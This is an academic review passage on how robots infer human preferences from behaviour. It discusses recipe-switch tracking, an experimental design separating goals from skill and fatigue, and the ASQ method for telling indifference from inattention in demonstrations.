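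### When the goal changes mid-task

A code that never changed would pass every test so far, so experimenters also have to change the goal while ability stays the same. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot whose partner switches recipes halfway through cooking. The robot has a list of 30 recipes and many possible sequences of steps for each. It keeps track of which of the person's past actions could belong to the same recipe. When no set of actions it is tracking fits any recipe, it infers that the person has changed their mind and works out which earlier steps are still useful.

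The robot also chooses actions that make the person's goal easier to identify. It does the jobs that many recipes share and leaves the person the ones that only a few recipes need. If the robot has already fetched the fruit, the person's next move is more likely to show whether they are making a smoothie or a parfait.

Ghose and colleagues simulated cooks switching from one recipe to another, covering all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes. The cooks made either no mistakes or a mistake at 10% of steps. After a switch, the robot settled on the new goal sooner than the comparison methods and wasted fewer steps. In one trial with a physical robot, a researcher acting as the cook changed from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when the researcher put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender, while a method that relied on recent actions didn't detect it until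 the last step.

This shows that a robot can follow a changing goal from behaviour alone when it has a list of possible goals, which a latent does not have. The simulation also assumed that the person and the robot could do every step equally well and equally fast, so only the goal or a random slip could explain an unexpected action. A real cook whose wrist hurts might open a jar of sauce instead of chopping tomatoes. If no stored recipe included the jar, the robot could wrongly infer that the cook's plan had changed.

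### Goal, tool and rest in one experiment

A crossed experiment would test every combination of goal, tool and rest. Each participant would unpack shopping with the robot twice in each of the eight conditions, in random order over several days. The top shelf should be awkward but possible to reach without the stool, because people who couldn't reach it at all would have no way to show that they wanted to.

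To vary the goal, the experimenters could pay a small or a large bonus for each item the participant personally arranges on the top shelf. Money is a crude substitute for a mother's visit, but they can adjust the amount. They should set it so that people use the top shelf about as often with the large bonus and no stool as with the small bonus and the stool, which recreates the two 50% cells. To vary the tool, they would provide the working stool or the sham. To vary rest, they would have participants start either fresh or after the shoulder exercise.

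After every session, the experimenters would store the code z along with what the person did, how long a standard reach took, the muscle measurements and what the person said they wanted. They should check each change person by person, as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues recommend for devaluation, because a bonus doesn't change the goal of someone who doesn't care about it.

The analysis compares people with themselves, so lasting differences such as height and handedness cancel out. Let Δ be a participant's average code in the large-bonus sessions minus their average code in the small-bonus ones. Its size is

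$$D^2=\Delta^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\Delta$$

where Σ describes how much the codes vary between sessions in the same condition. Dividing by this variation puts the shift in units of ordinary drift, and the result stays the same if training happens to rotate or stretch the latent's axes. The experimenters would compute the same quantity for the stool and for tiredness.

Drift alone makes D² larger than zero. With eight numbers in the code and 16 sessions, drift would add about 2 to D² for a single participant. If the experimenters first average Δ over 32 people, drift adds only about 0.06, so they could detect quite small shifts that most people share. To look for a direction that responds only to the goal, they should pick it using some participants and test it on the rest.

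| If the latent is | This result would count against it |
|---|---|
| A preference code | The stool or tiredness moves it nearly as far as the bonus does |
| A skill code | The bonus moves it while the stool and rest stay the same |
| A mixture | Only the bonus moves it, or only the stool and tiredness do |
| A summary of who shelved what | Its codes differ clearly between the two conditions with matched placements |

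Each result counts only if the change being tested also altered people's behaviour. The experimenters should also decide in advance how small a shift counts as the code staying the same, for example that the stool moves the code less than a quarter as far as the bonus does. Failing to find a significant shift doesn't show that the code stayed the same, as the moderate Bayes factors in the habit studies illustrate.

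None of these studies of habit, fatigue and changing goals took a code learned from human partners and tested it by changing the person's skill, habit or fatigue while the goal stayed fixed. Ghose and colleagues' robot chose from an explicit list of recipes, and Peternel and colleagues measured fatigue without learning a code for the person. Mon-Williams and colleagues swapped partners of different ability while the team's goal stayed the same, but the partners were simulated, and the swap changed the whole partner rather than ability alone.

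### When tiredness changes what people want

The main objection is that these interventions can also change preferences. If fatigue makes the woman want the robot to fill the top shelf, a code for her preferences should change, but the experiment would wrongly treat that change as evidence that the code doesn't represent them. A stool could have a similar effect if she discovers, once she can reach the shelf, that she enjoys arranging it.

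This is a good objection to a simple reading of the results, but experimenters can answer much of it by distinguishing lasting wants from momentary ones. After each session, they could ask her what she would like the robot to do right now and what she would like it to do on an ordinary day. Fatigue may well change her first answer but not her second. A code for lasting preferences should then stay the same, while a code for momentary ones should change and return to its earlier state when she has rested. If the stool has given her a new taste for arranging shelves, the change should persist after the stool is taken away. Gera and colleagues' phone game had comparison days both before and after the day the warehouse filled up, and a kitchen experiment could do the same.

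People also differ in how they respond to being tired, and experimenters can use that. Some want help, while others want to finish the job themselves. Among people who have done the tiring exercise, the shift along a chosen direction in the latent could be modelled as

$$\text{shift}=\alpha\times\text{rise in fatigue}+\beta\times\text{change in wish for help}$$

If the direction represents what people want at the moment, β should be large and α close to zero. If it represents fatigue, the reverse should hold. Noisy answers about wanting help would inflate the estimate of α, so the experimenters should ask more than once.

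Some robots already track what a person wants in the moment separately from the task. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, built an assembly robot that estimates which parts the person means to join next and, at a separate level, whether the person is working independently or wants the robot's guidance. The person can correct the robot when it wrongly concludes that they want guidance. By contrast, Peternel and colleagues' robot takes over whenever the fatigue index passes a threshold, which may annoy people who don't want relief.

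A household robot needs to estimate both what a woman wants and how tired she is. If she wants the tins on the top shelf, it should put them there on a Friday evening when her shoulders ache, but it shouldn't fill the shelf before she gets to it on Saturday morning.

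## Directing a person's attention and asking them to demonstrate again

A robot can change what a person attends to by telling them what to look at. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) built a teaching method on this idea in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. In their example, a person guides a robot arm by hand to show it how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and not hitting anything. She also wants the coffee kept away from a laptop, but it is hard to control everything at once, so the cup passes the laptop at a different distance each time. A robot that learns from her demonstrations may keep the cup upright but carry it too close to the laptop.

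Merker and colleagues designed ASQ (Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying) to find out whether someone like her doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't attending to it. ASQ learns an explicit reward function rather than a partner latent. The function has one weight for each named feature of the task, such as distance from the laptop, so the difference between not caring and not attending is much easier to write down than it would be for a latent, whose numbers aren't labeled.

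### Only the product is visible

ASQ assumes that the probability of a demonstration τ is

$$P(\tau\mid\theta,\beta)\;\propto\;\exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

Here φ_i(τ) measures feature i over the whole demonstration, θ_i is how much the person cares about that feature, and β_i is how much attention they pay to it. Earlier methods usually use a single β for all features, which assumes that people attend to every feature equally.

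Suppose the woman can carry the cup along either of two paths that differ only in their distance from the laptop, with φ = 0 for the near path and φ = 1 for the far one. The formula then reduces to the logit rule, and the log-odds that she chooses the far path are βθ.

| | Attention β | Preference θ | βθ | Takes the far path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends, but doesn't care | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Cares, but doesn't attend | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
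| Cares and attends | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Cares twice as much, attends half as much | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 73% |

No matter how many demonstrations she gives, they can reveal only the product βθ, not β or θ separately. If the robot asks her to watch the laptop and this raises β to 1, she will take the far path 73% of the time if she cares and 50% if she doesn't.

If θ is already known, a robot can estimate β instead. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) took the rewards as known and inferred which objects simulated drivers tended to overlook. They recovered a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was large enough to outweigh most of the drivers' bias, so the bias affected their driving less. ASQ instead assumes values for β and solves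 for θ.

Calling β "attention" is a simplification, because Merker and colleagues also attribute low values to physical difficulty and to training environments that rarely involve a feature. If the woman's wrist is too stiff to steer around the laptop, asking her to watch it won't change her path, so she may still care about the laptop even if she moves as before.

### How ASQ decides what to ask

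ASQ begins by measuring how much each feature varies across the person's demonstrations. People who are controlling something tend to keep it steady, so if the cup is always upright but its distance from the laptop is all over the place, she was probably neglecting the laptop. To judge how much variation is a lot, Merker and colleagues simulated demonstrators who attended to every possible combination of features. This gave them the typical variance of each feature when demonstrators attend to it and when they don't. For any set U of neglected features, the robot then computes

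$$P(U\mid\sigma^2)\;\propto\;P(U)\prod_i P(\sigma_i^2\mid o_i)$$

where σ_i² is the observed variance of feature i, and o_i is 0 if the feature is in U and 1 if it isn't. The robot asks about the most probable set.

This calculation can't separate indifference from inattention, because both make βθ zero and let the feature vary. The robot can only use it to choose which features to ask about. It also becomes slow with many features, since four features have 16 possible sets and eight have 256.

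Merker and colleagues therefore added a filter for scenes with irrelevant objects. They gave a language model, GPT-5.2, a description of the task and asked it whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary. ASQ ignores any feature for which the model answers no.

The robot names the neglected feature, says that it is uncertain how to handle it, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. It then fits one set of preferences θ to all the demonstrations, but with different values of β:

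| | Neglected feature | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations | Low β | High β |
| New demonstrations | High β | Low β |

Suppose the woman choosing between the two paths past the laptop takes the far one in five of her ten initial demonstrations and in three of four new ones. If the robot sets β to 1 throughout, it counts eight far paths out of 14 and estimates θ as ln(8/6), or 0.29. If it sets β to 0 for the initial ten, it counts only the new ones and estimates θ as ln 3, or 1.10. If she had taken the far path in just two of the four new demonstrations, both estimates would be zero, which is correct for someone who doesn't care which path she takes.

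The estimate of θ still depends on the assumed attention. With β = 2 for the new demonstrations, the same three far paths out of four give θ = 0.55. Merker and colleagues tuned the high and low values of β on simulated people, so a real person who responds less strongly to the prompt will seem to care less than she does.

### Simulated demonstrators

In the main simulation, a seven-jointed arm carried a coffee cup across a table. The simulated person wanted the cup upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and a human. This person first gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more that attended only to the features the robot had asked about. To test the learned reward function, the researchers used it to pick the best 20 paths from a test set, then scored those paths by the person's true preferences.

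Whichever single feature people neglected, ASQ did better than asking about features at random. It also came close to a version that knew the right feature in advance. There was little to improve when people neglected height above the table, because those who attended to the other three features kept the cup low anyway. When people neglected two features, ASQ still did better than random questions, but the margin varied.

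The researchers then added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker, which the simulated person didn't care about. When the language model filtered these out, ASQ matched or beat random questions in every case.

These results are encouraging for recovering a neglected preference. But the simulated person cared about all four original features and none of the added ones, and the language model was used to remove the added ones before the robot asked anything. The simulations therefore didn't include anyone like the woman in the first row of the table of paths, who attends to the laptop but doesn't care about it.

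### Twelve people and a real arm

Merker and colleagues then tested the questions on 12 people, who guided a Franka FR3 arm by hand. Each person worked under three conditions: the robot just asked for demonstrations, first showed how it would carry the mug, or named the feature it was uncertain about. The neglected feature was distance from a person in one task and distance from a laptop in the other. Participants gave three demonstrations per task in each condition, 216 in all.

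The researchers added each person's demonstrations to the same initial set and measured how much the learned reward function improved. They scaled the score so that 1 equals the full range of true rewards among the test paths.

| Before the demonstrations | Mean change in reward | Workload (out of 100) | People who liked it best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| The robot showed its own path | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
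| The robot named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The difference in reward was statistically significant (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001), though the improvement of 0.021 is only about 2% of the range. Demonstrations that people gave without an explanation made the learned reward function slightly worse. Workload and people's preferences did not differ significantly between the conditions. Some participants liked having a flawed path to repair, while others liked knowing exactly what to work on.

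Most of the benefit seems to come from the weighting. In the main comparison, the researchers applied it only when the robot had named the feature. Without it, the demonstrations that followed an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, almost the same as in the other two conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183), though explanations still did slightly better.

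Merker and colleagues reply that the robot can justifiably assume people focused on the laptop only if it asked them to. This is a fair point about the new demonstrations. But before it asks anything, the robot identifies which feature the initial demonstrations neglected, so it could discount those demonstrations under any condition. The ablation switched both parts of the weighting on or off together, so we can't tell which one helped.

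The demonstrations are also mixed evidence. Participants mostly said that they had emphasised the named feature, and they controlled the other features less tightly, as we would expect if their attention had moved. Yet their average score for distance from the laptop hardly changed, from 0.378 without guidance to 0.380 with an explanation (higher means further away), but the spread between people rose from 0.062 to 0.137. In the other task, the spread in distance from the person rose from 0.022 to 0.099.

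Merker and colleagues think people understood the request in two ways. Some showed the robot how to work at a safe distance from the laptop, while others kept as far away as they could. The researchers scored everyone against the same reward function, which always favoured more distance, so a participant who thought a moderate gap was best would have scored as a worse teacher.

### Nobody in the study was indifferent

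The researchers told participants all four objectives at the start and repeated them before each condition. This was a sensible way to study attention, since it held the goal fixed while the robot's request changed what people focused on. But it also gave everyone a reason to keep the mug away from the laptop, whatever they would have wanted at home, so the experiment can't show that ASQ recognises people who don't care about doing so.

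The robot's explanation also always named the right feature. In a real kitchen, the robot would have to infer that feature from the person's own demonstrations, and it might ask about the laptop when the person had neglected the angle of the cup. Because the initial demonstrations were fixed, no participant was correcting their own lapse of attention.

Another problem is that the language model judges what a typical person cares about. That is a reasonable starting point for coffee and laptops but a poor guide to unusual preferences. If the woman wants the cup kept away from the apple because she is about to eat it, the filter will probably remove the apple, and the robot will never ask about it. If she is happy for the cup to pass over an old laptop that no longer works, the model will still label the laptop relevant. Only her new demonstrations could show that she doesn't mind, and the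 study didn't test whether they would.

Merker and colleagues suggest asking people whether a feature matters before asking for demonstrations. I think this is the most useful extension because it lets the person say no. At present, the robot says it is uncertain about the laptop and asks the person to focus on it, which rather implies that she should do something about it.

### When the request creates the preference

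Experiments on food show that asking people to focus on something can strongly change what they do. In *Evidence accumulation, not 'self-control', explains dorsolateral prefrontal activation during normative choice*, Hutcherson, Tusche and Kable (2022) estimated how much weight people gave to healthiness and taste when choosing what to eat. When the researchers asked them to focus on health, the weight on healthiness rose from 0.0005 to 0.0042, and the weight on taste fell from 0.0058 to 0.0027. In *Focusing on Future Consequences Enhances Self-Controlled Dietary Choices*, Kruse, Korb and colleagues (2023) found that people chose the healthier food 66% of the time when told to focus on long-term consequences and 24% when told to focus on short-term ones.

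These people may have cared about their health all along and been reminded of it by the instruction, or they may just have been doing as the researchers asked. The estimated weights are like βθ, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right. The same problem arises when a robot asks the woman to focus on the laptop, and ASQ would attribute any change to a preference she already had.

Experimenters could check whether people are only following instructions by having the robot sometimes name an object they have no reason to avoid, such as the marker. If people steer around the marker as carefully as they do the laptop, the new demonstrations mostly reflect their willingness to do what the robot asks. A later session without requests would also help, though someone who goes back to her old path may have stopped paying attention again.

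In the household where the woman leaves the top shelf alone, the robot could say that it is unsure how she wants that shelf arranged and ask her to show it. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Why she leaves the shelf alone | When the robot asks about it | The following week, without a request |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to arrange it but never looks up | Arranges it | May forget again |
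| She doesn't care | Leaves it, or arranges it to be helpful | Leaves it |
| She wants to arrange it but can't reach | Tries and fails, or leaves it | Leaves it |

No row has a unique pattern, so the robot would need to combine the request with other evidence. A stool would help with the last row, and for the other two the robot could ask her whether the shelf matters to her.

### Choices and corrections instead of new demonstrations

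Asking someone to demonstrate again gives more work to a person who has already struggled to show everything at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the same researchers instead had the robot show two paths and ask which one the person preferred. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person demonstrated well and discards its estimate for the neglected one. It then picks the two paths for which it expects the person's answer to be most informative, usually a pair that differs in the neglected feature.

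In simulation, this approach scored 13.0% higher than a standard method after five questions. In a study with 12 people, discarding the misleading estimate and naming the neglected feature each improved the learned reward function, and doing both improved it more. Naming the feature also lowered people's workload from about 25 to about 17 out of 100. Physical demand was 3.8, compared with 31.7 for people who guided the arm in the ASQ study.

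Choices between paths should be a better test of indifference, because someone who doesn't care about the laptop can pick either path without having to demonstrate anything. But in this study, the researchers also told participants what the objectives were, gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, and used simulated initial demonstrations. The narrow questions taught the robot about the laptop but not how to balance it against the other objectives. In simulations with one neglected feature, the score eventually fell as the robot asked more of these questions. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the rest.

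Corrections can be as ambiguous as demonstrations. If the woman pushes the arm away from a laptop with a cup beside it, she may be protecting either one. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let the person move the objects instead of the arm. The robot repeats the same motion, so the correction can only be about the object that was moved. With edits that moved the laptop, one of their models learned that the laptop was the object that mattered. None of the models could learn this from corrections to the arm. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so we don't yet know how other people would use the method.

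Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 real corrections from 120 people. Their method learns from when people interrupt a robot as well as from what they change. It assumes that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting worse until they stepped in. But someone who is looking elsewhere will step in late, and the method has no separate term for attention. What people really valued can't be observed, so Wang and Fitzgerald tested whether the method could infer the task's goal and predict when the next correction would come. It did both well, but these tests have the same limits as other tests of prediction.

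### Using directed attention with a partner latent

A robot with a partner latent can't copy ASQ directly, because its code has no separate weight for the laptop or the top shelf. It could still look for things the person does inconsistently, ask about them, and record what happens next. The encoder would need an input showing that the robot had asked. Otherwise it would treat a week when the woman arranged the shelf on request the same as a week when she did it unprompted.

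A new stool shouldn't change a code for a woman's preferences, but a request to look up may properly do so, because her behaviour can now show a want that it didn't show before. Before the request, women who want to arrange the shelf but never look up may have the same code as women who don't care how it is arranged. Afterwards, a preference code should separate the two groups.

With an information bottleneck like ToMnet's, the part of the code about the shelf should have a wide spread before the request and a narrower one after the woman has arranged the shelf with care. If the spread was already narrow before she had looked up, the robot was treating her inattention as a preference.
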